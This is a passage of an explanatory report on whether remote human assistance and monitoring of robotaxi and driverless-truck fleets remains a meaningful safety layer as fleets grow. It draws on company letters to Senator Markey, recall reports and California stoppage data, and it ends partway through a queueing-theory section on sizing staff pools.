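# Does remote human backup stay meaningful as robot fleets grow?

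## What is remote human fallback, and when is it a real safety layer?

Remote human fallback is help from a person at a distance when a robot's software fails or can't choose an action with enough confidence. Companies that run driverless taxis, trucks and delivery robots keep staff in distant control rooms for this purpose, as do operators of metros with no staff on board. The remote person sometimes only gives advice and sometimes takes over the steering and speed.

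In an ordinary request for remote help, a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, might come to roadworks where the cones are set out in an odd pattern. One lane is closed, but the car's automated driving system (the hardware and software that drive it without a human) cannot determine which one. The system sends a remote person a confirmation request (a question to answer or a proposed action to approve), in this case asking which lane is closed.

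According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent who picks up the request sees live pictures from the car's exterior cameras beside a 3D reconstruction of what the car perceives, and can rewind the footage to see what led to the situation. The agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, draw a path for it to consider. The driving system stays in control of the car and checks each suggestion against what its sensors show at that moment. It may follow the suggestion, wait, or stop. If the car cannot start moving again, Waymo may send roadside staff to drive it away.

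The whole exchange takes seconds on average, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter, after he had sent questions about remote staff to seven companies. The agent then returns to a pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car. Waymo also told Markey that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an agent replies. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how much the humans contribute.

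### Assistance, driving, monitoring and stopping

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary engineering document usually called J3016. It defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant human gives a driverless vehicle when the driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. The stated purpose is "to facilitate trip continuation". In both of the document's examples, the lane is blocked, but the vehicle is not about to hit anything when the human steps in. In one, a vehicle cannot get past unannounced roadworks, and a person supplies a new path. In the other, a vehicle has stopped for an object that looks too big to drive over, and a person sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

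In remote driving, by contrast, the distant person does some or all of the real-time driving (braking, steering, accelerating, changing gear) and has authority to overrule the software. Tesla told Markey that its operators may take direct control as a last resort, starting at 2 mph or less and never exceeding 10 mph.

Remote assistance and remote driving can be hard to tell apart from the control room. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by where the human's input goes in the vehicle. The human is assisting if the input feeds the software's perception or planning, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. Someone turning a steering wheel would still only be assisting if the car treated the turn as a hint about the scene. Waymo, which reports that it has never used remote driving, has a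 tool with which a specially trained agent could prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo had used the tool only in training. Whether it counts as assistance or driving under Shi and colleagues' criterion depends on which part of the car's software handles the prompt.

Continuous remote monitoring means that somebody watches one or more vehicles throughout the trip and looks for trouble. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, list it as a separate mode of operation, while Shi and colleagues treat it as something that accompanies assistance or driving. SAE International's J3016 names five human roles, and a person who only watches is not one of them. It does distinguish monitoring from receptivity, since someone can notice a telephone ringing without having monitored the telephone. Most remote assistants are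 receptive in this sense. Waymo states in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents do not continuously monitor a vehicle or a set of vehicles.

The minimal risk condition is the stable, stationary state a vehicle comes to when it cannot or should not continue its trip. SAE International's J3016 grades automation by level, and at Level 4, which covers driverless taxis confined to certain streets and conditions, the driving system must be able to reach this state unaided. SAE uses "fallback" only for the response that leads to this state. By that definition, a remote human is the fallback only at Level 3, where the system may pass the problem to a person who must be ready to respond. A Level 4 car performs the fallback itself, and the remote human usually gets involved afterwards.

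A stopped car is not always safe. The definition covers both a car parked on the shoulder with its hazard lights on and one stopped in its lane of travel. A legal commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) singles out the term as ambiguous. The ambiguity matters for remote fallback because a person who moves a stopped car removes a hazard if it was in a fast lane, but only saves someone a wait if it was in a parking bay.

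### Four jobs under one name

The same remote staff may do several quite different things, and people often offer evidence about one of them as though it settled another.

Remote assistants are usually too slow to prevent a sudden crash. At 30 mph a car covers about 13 metres every second, and the assistant has to look, understand and reply. That takes longer than the radio link, for which Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. Hans, who works for the remote-driving firm Vay, and Walter point out that remote assistance can only begin once the car has stopped. Waymo told Markey that it does not design requests for remote assistance for real-time collision avoidance. A remote assistant can still prevent a crash when the danger builds slowly, for instance when a car sits in a live lane or is waiting for approval of a bad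 plan.

J3016 describes the job of getting a stuck robot moving again. Failure at this job mostly causes delays, and these can affect other people as well as the passenger. The Spokesman-Review reported that during a power cut in San Francisco, residents posted pictures of driverless cars blocking intersections. Tesla similarly justifies its low-speed remote driving as a way to move a car out of a "compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or a field technician.

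Dealing with the aftermath of an incident takes different skills. Waymo gives this work to a senior group in the United States, its Event Response Team, which talks to police and riders after a collision, arranges towing and collects data for regulators. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a shooting in Austin where bystanders pleaded with an unresponsive Waymo car to move. A police officer scanned a code on its side to reach the company and got into the front seat about 30 seconds later. He or she then took nearly another minute, in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automation and drive the car into a garage. The episode lasted under three minutes, and remote staff affected only how long the car stood in the way.

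Existing terms cover stopping a whole fleet least well. Shi and colleagues use "remote intervention" for a person overriding one vehicle's software to trigger a safe stop or deactivate the vehicle. SAE International's closest term is "fleet operations", which covers tasks from dispatching cars to managing emergencies and dealing with the police. A fleet-wide stop is different in kind because it may be needed when no single car has detected a problem. If a software update has introduced a fault, every car may keep driving without reporting a problem, so somebody has to see the pattern across all of them. As the fleet grows, that person's decision has greater consequences because one order reaches more vehicles.

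### Five conditions for help to work

For remote fallback to prevent a particular harm, five things have to happen in order. The robot must ask, the link must work, a person must answer in time, the answer must be right, and the robot must act on it. The chance that all five happen is the product of their conditional probabilities:

P(harm prevented) = P(robot asks) × P(link works, given that it asks) × P(answer comes in time, given both) × P(answer is right, given all of those) × P(robot acts on it, given all of those)

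No factor can exceed one, so the product cannot exceed the smallest factor. Even excellent training for remote agents therefore adds very little in situations where the car does not request help.

Remote fallback depends on the robot asking for help, and this is the condition the control room can do least about. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, says in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent calls are not a safety problem, but a car that should call and instead "is driving confused without realizing it" is one. Continuous monitoring could partly make up for this, because a person who is watching can step in without being asked, while agents who wait for requests cannot.

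The link has to carry pictures from the car to the remote person and an answer back. Companies design their cars to handle losing it, and Waymo and Motional, another robotaxi developer, both state that a car without a usable connection will bring itself to a safe stop. The stop may well prevent harm, but it is the work of the car, not the remote person.

Whether remote help arrives in time depends on how soon harm could occur as well as how quickly staff respond. A half-minute response is fast enough for a car in a quiet side street but too slow for one about to enter a junction. Waiting times also depend on how many other robots need help at the same time. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars sent what the company called a "concentrated spike" of requests as they encountered dead traffic lights.

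To answer correctly, the agent must understand a scene through cameras, often within seconds and without having watched the car arrive. Agents need training for this, and the industry has only recently written common guidance on it, in SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026). A wrong answer can be worse than none. When the agent tells a stationary car that the object ahead is an empty bag, the car leaves a safe state because of what the agent said. Shi and colleagues warn that such input may lead the software to disregard an object it had detected. They say someone must then watch continuously, because the car's own collision avoidance may no longer be reliable.

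The car acts on the answer, and most companies let its software reject the advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because it had spotted a cyclist about to cross it, then took the route once the way was clear. This veto blocks some bad advice, but it sometimes blocks good advice too. Remote help also doesn't guarantee that the car will get moving. *Fleet response* gives the odd cones as an example of a routine question, yet *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation* describes a 2021 ride in which a car faced a similar problem, a coned-off lane whose closure was obvious only at the intersections. The car stalled in the middle of the street for minutes at a time, and calling remote help did not free it.

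The factors in the formula are conditional, so they should reflect how often the link works and how fast staff reply when a car needs help. An operator can measure both on an average day, but conditions can be worse when help is needed. A power cut, for example, can darken the traffic lights, strain the mobile network and fill the queue in the same minute. Multiplying everyday averages would then overstate how reliable the fallback is. Anyone who writes a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, has to account for this when estimating the factors.

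### The removal test

Remote fallback is a real safety layer to the extent that removing it would measurably raise harm. The comparison is with the same robots on the same streets, still making every safe stop they can make on their own, but with nobody in the control room. If injuries would barely increase without operators, the fallback is nominal, meaning it exists on paper or on a staff list but rarely changes whether harm occurs.

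A nominal result on this test can be good news about the robot. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that if a remote specialist fails to respond, for whatever reason, the truck's safety should not be affected, because the truck will make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. If a truck fully meets this requirement, its remote staff are by design only nominal protection against crashes. The company may still need them badly to deliver freight on time, but they are not an extra reason to think the truck is safe.

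The effect of remote staff can also differ by task. An operator's staff might not measurably reduce collisions but help a great deal after them, so a single verdict on "remote humans" would hide that difference. The effect can even be negative, if agents guide cars into trouble more often than they get them out of it.

A company can gather evidence on whether remote backup improves safety without withdrawing it. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle. A company with such logs could compare requests that got a late answer, or none, with similar requests that got a prompt one. The comparison would be imperfect, since late answers are more common on days when other things are also going wrong, but it would be far more direct evidence than the number of agents or the speed of the link.

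Companies describe this layer differently. Motional calls its remote assistance a support, not a "failsafe". Waymo rules out real-time collision avoidance in its letter, but there it also calls having the car ask for help even when it could confidently proceed "a helpful safety redundancy". Koopman thinks remote assistance, as the industry defines it, improves availability but not safety. Senator Markey's office disagrees and says remote operators play "an important and little-understood role in safe AV operation".

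People also disagree about how growth will affect this layer. One view is that growth will weaken it because each agent will serve more robots (in February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, including idle ones), a shared emergency will bring more calls at once, and staff who seldom see hard cases will handle them worse. On regulation, Markey's office concludes that cars with nobody on board need far stricter safeguards for remote help than cars with a human behind the wheel. The opposite view is that growth will make the layer unnecessary because the software learns from every mile. Waymo reports that its requests per mile have fallen materially, Hans and Walter expect the need for support to shrink as systems learn, and Shi and colleagues note that the field regards remote operation as a bridging technology. A third possibility is that humans stay but their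 work changes, with fewer questions about cones and more dealings with police, stranded riders and fleet-wide faults. The newsletter Changing Lanes takes a similar view, comparing remote assistance to the dispatcher a taxi driver radios in an ambiguous situation and calling it necessary infrastructure.

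## How much do driverless cars and trucks depend on remote staff today?

Senator Edward Markey questioned seven American companies in February 2026. All of them keep remote staff for their vehicles, but none would tell him how often those staff help. Outsiders can therefore describe who the staff are and what they are allowed to do, but can only estimate how much the vehicles rely on them.

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February, with 14 questions about staffing, training, delays, security and crashes. The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that some of the company's remote assistants worked in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Futurism reported that Peña declined to say how many remote staff Waymo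 had. The company gave a number two weeks later. All seven companies had replied to Markey by late March, and his staff used their letters and some follow-up correspondence to write *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had roughly 70 agents on duty for its 3,000 cars. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. The other six letters don't include a headcount. Aurora named its two sites, in Texas and Pennsylvania, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said only that it employs "a relatively small number".

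Waymo is therefore the only company whose fleet ratio (robots per remote worker on duty) can be calculated from the letters. It has about 43 vehicles per agent (3,000 divided by 70), counting idle vehicles.

That ratio overstates the usual load, because a parked or charging car rarely needs advice about the road. Waymo also reported that the fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. If a working car averages 10 to 20 mph, including time at traffic lights, then 1,200 to 2,400 cars are on the road at a typical moment, or 17 to 34 per agent. This range is rough because the speeds are assumed. It is also a weekly average, so the figure will be closer to 43 on a busy evening, when most of the fleet is out.

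Other facts raise the load. Waymo sends each request to an agent certified for that type of task, so not all 70 can take every call, and the 70 include the Event Response Team. But no agent is assigned 43 particular cars to watch. The ratio measures how thinly Waymo spreads its staff, not how often a car would be stuck without them.

Waymo does not appear to have published a newer staffing figure, although its service has grown. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo operated in six cities in February and 13 metropolitan areas by September, and that the company does not disclose its exact fleet size. In California, where companies must file trip data, Waymo drove about 8.2 million miles in February, or 290,000 a day, according to the site Platform Aeronaut. By the third quarter, the daily figure was about 360,000. The ratio of 43 to 1 applies to February 2026, and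 the current ratio could be higher or lower.

### What remote staff may do

All of the seven companies except Tesla told Markey that their remote staff do not drive. The table draws on the letters and on the follow-up answers that Markey's office published.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | None given |
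| May Mobility | Approve the car's proposal or suggest another | Michigan | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest a path | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, nudge the car, or drive it at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | None given |
| Waymo | Advise; prompt a stopped car to creep at 2 mph (never used outside training) | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
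| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | United States | Worst case 333 ms |

Aurora built its trucks without remote steering, braking or acceleration, partly so that an intruder who got into the network could not drive them. Tesla's operators can drive its cars remotely, but before resorting to that they can edit a route, reboot a system or nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards.

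When an operator does drive, their mistakes can cause a crash more or less directly. Electrek (2026) found three crashes in federal reports that happened while someone was driving a Tesla remotely. In July 2025 a car would not go forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for support. The remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Both crashes were in Austin, and neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The third was in Houston. Tesla's 10 mph cap limits the force of a crash but evidently does not prevent crashes.

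Critics think the companies overstate the difference between advising and driving. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together. He has a point, because bad advice can also do harm. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it wrong information. But the difference still matters for judging how much a car depends on remote staff. An advice-only car has to be able to drive any path it accepts, while a Tesla under remote control is not driving itself for those few metres.

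### Delays and distance

Markey's office says the range of delays suggests that each company sets its own safety threshold. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote assistance. Waymo replied that network routing matters much more than physical distance, since its American centres are over 1,000 miles apart yet have the same delay. Markey's office answered that Waymo's delay is still two-thirds longer for its overseas staff than for its American staff.

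Both statements are true, but the extra tenth of a second makes little difference to advice that takes an agent several seconds to give. It would matter much more for remote driving, because the operator steers by a picture that is already out of date. Tesla, the only company that permits remote driving, gave Markey no delay figure.

Markey also objects that agents in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences rather than American ones. Waymo says it trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars operate, recertifies them every six months, and gives the most complex emergencies only to staff in the United States.

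### Questions the car answers for itself

Waymo's main argument that its cars do not depend heavily on remote staff is that the cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an agent replies. For example, a car might send a request to check whether a lane is closed, detect a van pulling out of that lane two seconds later, and drive on before an agent answers.

But "vast majority" is a share, and nobody outside the company knows the total number of requests. If the cars resolved 95% of 10,000 requests, people would still have to handle 500, and those would probably be harder than average because the software had already resolved the easy ones. The cars may also have resolved some requests incorrectly. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how often the car's answer matched the one an agent would have given.

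In a filing to California's regulator about the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo (2026) said that a car that sends a confirmation request at a dark traffic light waits until a remote agent has dealt with it. So even if a fleet's cars resolve most requests without staff, they can still depend completely on staff at dark traffic lights during a power cut.

Motional's letter has a similar gap. The company reported that unusual static obstacles, such as a badly parked lorry, accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This is good evidence that its cars have become better at getting round such obstacles, but it does not show that they use remote help less often overall, because Motional did not give the total number of interactions for either year.

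### Why the companies withheld the rate

Markey asked each company how many remote sessions it had per mile or per trip, and what share of them changed the vehicle's plan. The companies that explained why they refused to answer gave several reasons.

Waymo called the data trade secrets that would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress and growth plans. Tesla also cited trade secrets. Nuro added that disclosing details could create security weaknesses or compromise privacy. May Mobility objected that companies have no standard way of counting, so their numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading", and said its own rate keeps changing as the technology improves. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies, and offered a private briefing on operational details.

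Markey's office was not persuaded. It argues that companies that make bold public claims about safety should tell the public how often people step in, and that frequent help would undermine their claims to autonomy. It criticized Tesla most, because Tesla permits remote driving and has used the name "Full Self-Driving" for a system that needs constant supervision. Markey has since asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate, and is preparing legislation.

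May Mobility is right that raw counts would mislead. Waymo's agents also check whether a car is clean or occupied, and a company that counted those checks would look more dependent on remote staff than one that did not. But a shared definition of what to count would fix that. Protecting trade secrets is a reason to keep figures out of a letter that a senator may publish, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator who can keep them confidential.

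Tesla has also withheld information about crashes, not just commercial detail. Markey asked about every crash in which remote assistance had played a part. Tesla skipped that question in its reply of 26 March, although both Austin crashes had already happened. The crashes became public in May, when Tesla removed the redactions from its federal crash narratives.

### A partial count from California

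California has moved towards a shared definition. In 2024 the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid robotaxi rides, ordered companies to report "stoppage events". These occur when a car stops, cannot proceed without outside help (including remote help) and stays put for a set time, which is 30 seconds for fleet totals and two minutes for reports on individual incidents. San Francisco had argued that a record of every call for remote assistance could be useful. Waymo, Zoox and Cruise, which then ran robotaxis, wanted to report only cars that someone had to retrieve by hand.

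The resulting data come closest to providing a public intervention rate. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars made 161,824 "remote assistance stops" in California in the third quarter of 2026. On average, a car stopped and received remote help about 4 times per 100 rides, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles (about once every 200 miles). The rate per mile was the same in the second quarter.

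The number probably follows the commission's 30-second definition, which would exclude shorter stops and any help given to a moving car. It may also include help that the car didn't need. Waymo told the commission that it cannot always determine whether a car could have continued on its own unless an expert reviews the stop.

Even so, the rate allows a rough check on the staffing figures. If it held across the whole fleet in February, four million miles a week would have produced nearly 20,000 such stops, or about 117 an hour. Shared among 70 agents, that is fewer than two each per hour. Waymo says its interactions typically last only seconds, so these stops alone could not have kept 70 people busy. Either the agents mostly do other work, or Waymo keeps a lot of spare capacity for unusually busy hours. The public data don't show which, and the answer greatly affects how far the company could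 safely cut staff.

Other companies' filings are even harder to compare. Platform Aeronaut lists 935 driverless stoppage incidents for Zoox in the second quarter of 2026 and 50,433 driverless trips, or a little under 2 incidents per 100 trips. The 935 incidents are rows in a data file, and the incident reports should cover only stops of two minutes or more. Zoox's lower number therefore doesn't show that its cars need less help than Waymo's.

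### Three figures that would settle it

To know how much a fleet depends on its remote staff, an outsider would need to know how many requests it makes per mile, what share of them a person answers before the car resolves the matter, and in what share of those the answer changed the outcome. Multiplied together, they give the rate at which people make a difference:

consequential answers per mile = requests per mile × share answered × share of answers that changed the outcome

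Suppose a fleet makes 20 requests per 1,000 miles, people answer a tenth of them, and a tenth of those answers change what happens. People then change what happens once every 5,000 miles, or 800 times a week for a fleet driving four million miles a week. These inputs are invented, and the result would be ten times larger if every answer mattered.

Companies should already have the first two figures. Waymo tracks its request rate by city and time of day to plan staffing, and May Mobility keeps a database of remote interactions. The last figure is harder to get because it requires knowing what the car would have done without the remote worker's answer. A company could estimate it by recording which action the car's software rated best before the answer arrived, or by replaying the scene in simulation without the answer. It would also have to count answers that prevented delays separately from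 those that prevented injuries, since a fleet could depend heavily on people to avoid delays but hardly at all to avoid injuries.

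## Which failures can a remote person still catch as autonomy improves?

A remote person who waits for requests can catch a failure only if the car detects a problem and someone still has time to respond. As software improves, the share of failures that meet both conditions could rise or fall.

A remote person has too little time to catch most sudden dangers. Waymo does not design its requests for real-time collision avoidance, and according to Zoox's letter, its remote staff do not have to respond in real time to avoid a collision.

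Recognition is harder to define, because a car can detect a hazard without treating it as a reason to stop or ask for help. Two recalls Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) are examples. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross, and slow down without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. For remote help, "recognise" therefore has to mean that the car identifies a situation it should not handle alone.

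A company can widen that category by having its cars request help at lower levels of uncertainty, as Waymo does. This catches more doubtful cases but also produces more requests. It does little to catch mistakes made with high confidence, such as a car classifying a closed lane as open.

### How better software changes the mix

Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 dangerous situations in a year and recognises 900 of them. Assume for now that all 900 leave enough time for a remote person to respond, so remote help is possible in 90% of the situations. Better software then removes 90% of the recognised situations but only half of the others. That leaves 90 recognised and 50 unrecognised, and the share in which remote help is possible falls to 64%.

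The opposite can happen if the car gets better at monitoring itself. Suppose the improved software also flags 40 of the 50 situations it used to miss. It still can't handle them, but it now requests help. The total stays at 140 situations, and a remote person can reach 130 of them.

| | Recognised | Not recognised | Share a remote person could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 900 | 100 | 90% |
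| Better driving | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| Better driving and better self-monitoring | 130 | 10 | 93% |

These numbers are invented, and they overstate how many failures a remote person could catch, because not every recognised situation leaves time for an answer. If only a third did, a person could reach 30% of the original 1,000 and 21% of the 140 in the second row.

In both scenarios the roads get safer per mile driven, but fleets also grow. If the fleet in the second row drove ten times as many miles, it would meet 900 recognised dangers a year and 500 unrecognised ones. The control room would be as busy as it was at the start, but the dangers that no car reports would have risen from 100 to 500, and hiring more agents would not help with those.

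The share may fall because failures that prompt a request for help are easier to find and train on. Every request leaves a record of what the car needed help with and what a person advised, and Motional's letter describes turning such records into training data that should reduce the need for help. A failure the car doesn't recognise produces no request, so the company has to find it some other way, such as from a crash, a police complaint or a search through driving logs. If the company does find it, it can train its cars to recognise that kind of failure.

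The public evidence does not show whether the share of failures a remote person can catch is rising or falling. Waymo's requests per mile have fallen, but that would happen whether its cars met fewer problems or overlooked more of them. Motional's figures on static obstacles come from its remote interactions, so they omit cases where the car should have asked for help and did not. Crash data include both the failures a car noticed and those it overlooked, but do not separate them. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million miles. That is good evidence that the total danger is low, but it does not show how many of the remaining crashes a remote person could have prevented.

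Recalls seem to support the first scenario, since several concern cars that kept driving when they should have stopped. But recalls are a skewed sample, because if a car asks for help and an agent resolves the problem, there may never be a recall.

### A collision with no time to ask

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving past a queue of stopped cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old got out of the last car in the queue and quickly crossed the road between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

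The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, published preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The only remote involvement they record came after the impact, when a Waymo agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

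The agent probably could not have acted sooner. At 17 mph, a car travels 7.6 metres a second. With Waymo's usual delay of about 150 milliseconds each way, the car would have travelled more than two metres while the picture and the agent's response were in transit, and another 7.6 metres for each second the agent took to react. Even someone watching only this car, with a finger on a brake button, would have been slower than the car's own software.

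A remote person could have helped only by acting much earlier, for instance by instructing the whole fleet to drive very slowly past schools at drop-off time or to avoid those streets. They could do this without a request from any car.

Remote staff can still limit harm after an impact by calling emergency services promptly, which would matter more after a serious injury. They might also check that it is safe for the car to move. Nusca recalls that in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck. Such a check only works if the car waits for it. Waymo told Markey that it designs collision alerts to reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, but that its cars will pull over with or without a person's confirmation.

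### Closed lanes on the freeway

In Waymo's trouble with roadworks, by contrast, a person might have had time to act. At 55 mph a car covers about 250 metres in ten seconds, and a freeway closure can be much longer than that. A remote agent who knew that a car had entered a closure might have got it to slow down or leave before it reached any workers.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) includes Waymo's chronology of its cars driving into construction zones. In six events on 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributed the problem to software that failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It suspended freeway driving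 and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

The filing does not record whether any of these cars requested help, or what remote staff did. The Phoenix cars probably did not request help with the closures, since they had not recognised the signs. The Bay Area cases are less clear, because a car might have detected the cones but prioritised another hazard.

Part of Waymo's remedy was better self-monitoring, with new software that slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Waymo also made operational changes to identify planned closures in advance and to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a car is in a zone. The last change suggests that Waymo thought its remote staff could do more for a car already inside, although the filing doesn't explain how.

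Freeway rides returned gradually from late July, but closed-lane incidents recurred. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. That makes 11 incidents after the June fix, compared with 13 cars or events in the earlier chronology. To tell whether the fix lowered the rate, we would also need to know how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period.

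On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the department cited two incidents. Three cars had entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had been involved in an incident with highway patrol vehicles in San Francisco. In the San Francisco incident, the Waymo car tried to get past a traffic break, in which police cars hold back the vehicles behind them. An officer at the scene intervened by swerving in front of the car to make it slow down, according to footage described by Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

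The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stressed that the Route 101 encounters had involved no injuries or collisions, but it also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets. It then filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, which Rivers takes to be the whole fleet. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had fixed the hand-signal problem before it filed. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy for closed lanes, and it was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

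The DMV's public statements about its order and the press accounts of the November recalls mention neither a request for help nor any action by remote staff. The cars may never have requested help, or the answer may have been late or wrong. Agents may also have helped some cars out of the closed lanes, which would be consistent with the lack of injuries. The incidents show that remote backup did not keep the cars out of the closures, but they don't show which of the five conditions failed.

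For California to lift its freeway ban, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are supposed to handle. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* lists no condition about the number of remote staff or how fast they answer.

### Watching cars that have not asked

A person continuously monitoring a car could step in as it approached a line of cones, even if the software had classified the lane as open. Continuous monitoring would help most with failures like the Phoenix ones, which the car doesn't detect but which develop slowly enough for a person to act.

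The American companies mostly do not work this way. Zoox told Markey that its remote staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" for a car until it sends a request. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car whenever they like, so an operator worried about a car that has not sent a request cannot look through its cameras.

Passengers partly fill this gap. According to Tesla's letter, riders can also ask for help, so a rider who sees workers ahead can call for help even if the car doesn't. But robotaxis are sometimes empty, as the car in Santa Monica was.

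Monitoring every car is expensive because the number of watchers grows with the number of cars on the road. If each watcher can follow four cars, a company with 2,000 cars on the road needs 500 people on duty, about seven times as many as Waymo had in February. With 20,000 cars it needs 5,000. At one watcher per car, it would need as many people as a taxi firm with the same number of cars on the road has drivers. Staff who answer requests are cheaper to scale because one pool can serve the whole fleet. Better software reduces the number of requests, but it reduces the number of watchers only if the company gives each of them more cars, and then each car gets less attention.

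The work would also become uneventful. At February's rate of four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would have driven about 21 million miles between 1 October and 6 November, or 2.6 million for each of the eight closed-lane incidents. A person watching four cars that average 15 mph sees 60 miles of driving an hour, so they would see one such incident about every 44,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work. Other failures would occur in between, and someone who watched only freeway driving would see closed-lane incidents more often. Still, few people could stay alert for events this rare.

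Selective monitoring is more practical. A company could watch only cars that are approaching a known closure or are in their first few weeks on new software. Waymo's driverless freeway service is suspended, but according to Nusca the company is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which is stricter than selective monitoring. One person per car is affordable for a test programme but not for a service that gives half a million rides a week.

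People can also watch places instead of cars, which becomes more valuable as a fleet grows. An employee who learns that a ramp has closed can block it on the map for every car at once. If the three cars near Burlingame arrived one after another, this could have kept the second and third out. But someone would have had to notice the first entry, and a car that has misread a closure will not report it. The alert would have to come from elsewhere, such as a police call, a rider's complaint, or software that compares the cars' routes with the highway agency's list of planned closures.

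## What happens when many vehicles need help at once?

A few dozen remote agents can serve thousands of cars because the cars rarely need help at the same moment. The agents can't keep up when a shared cause, such as a power cut, leaves many cars needing help at once. Waymo's agents fell behind this way during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Three months later, at least 100 robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, in central China, probably for a different reason.

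### The square-root rule

Services that share a pool of staff, such as call centres, can size it with a rule from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines:

staff = R + b√R

R is the average number of people who are busy, which equals requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. If 50 requests arrive every minute and each takes half a minute, R is 25. The second term is the spare staff. When requests arrive independently, the number of people needed at any moment varies around R with a standard deviation of about √R, and b sets how many standard deviations of extra demand the staff can handle.

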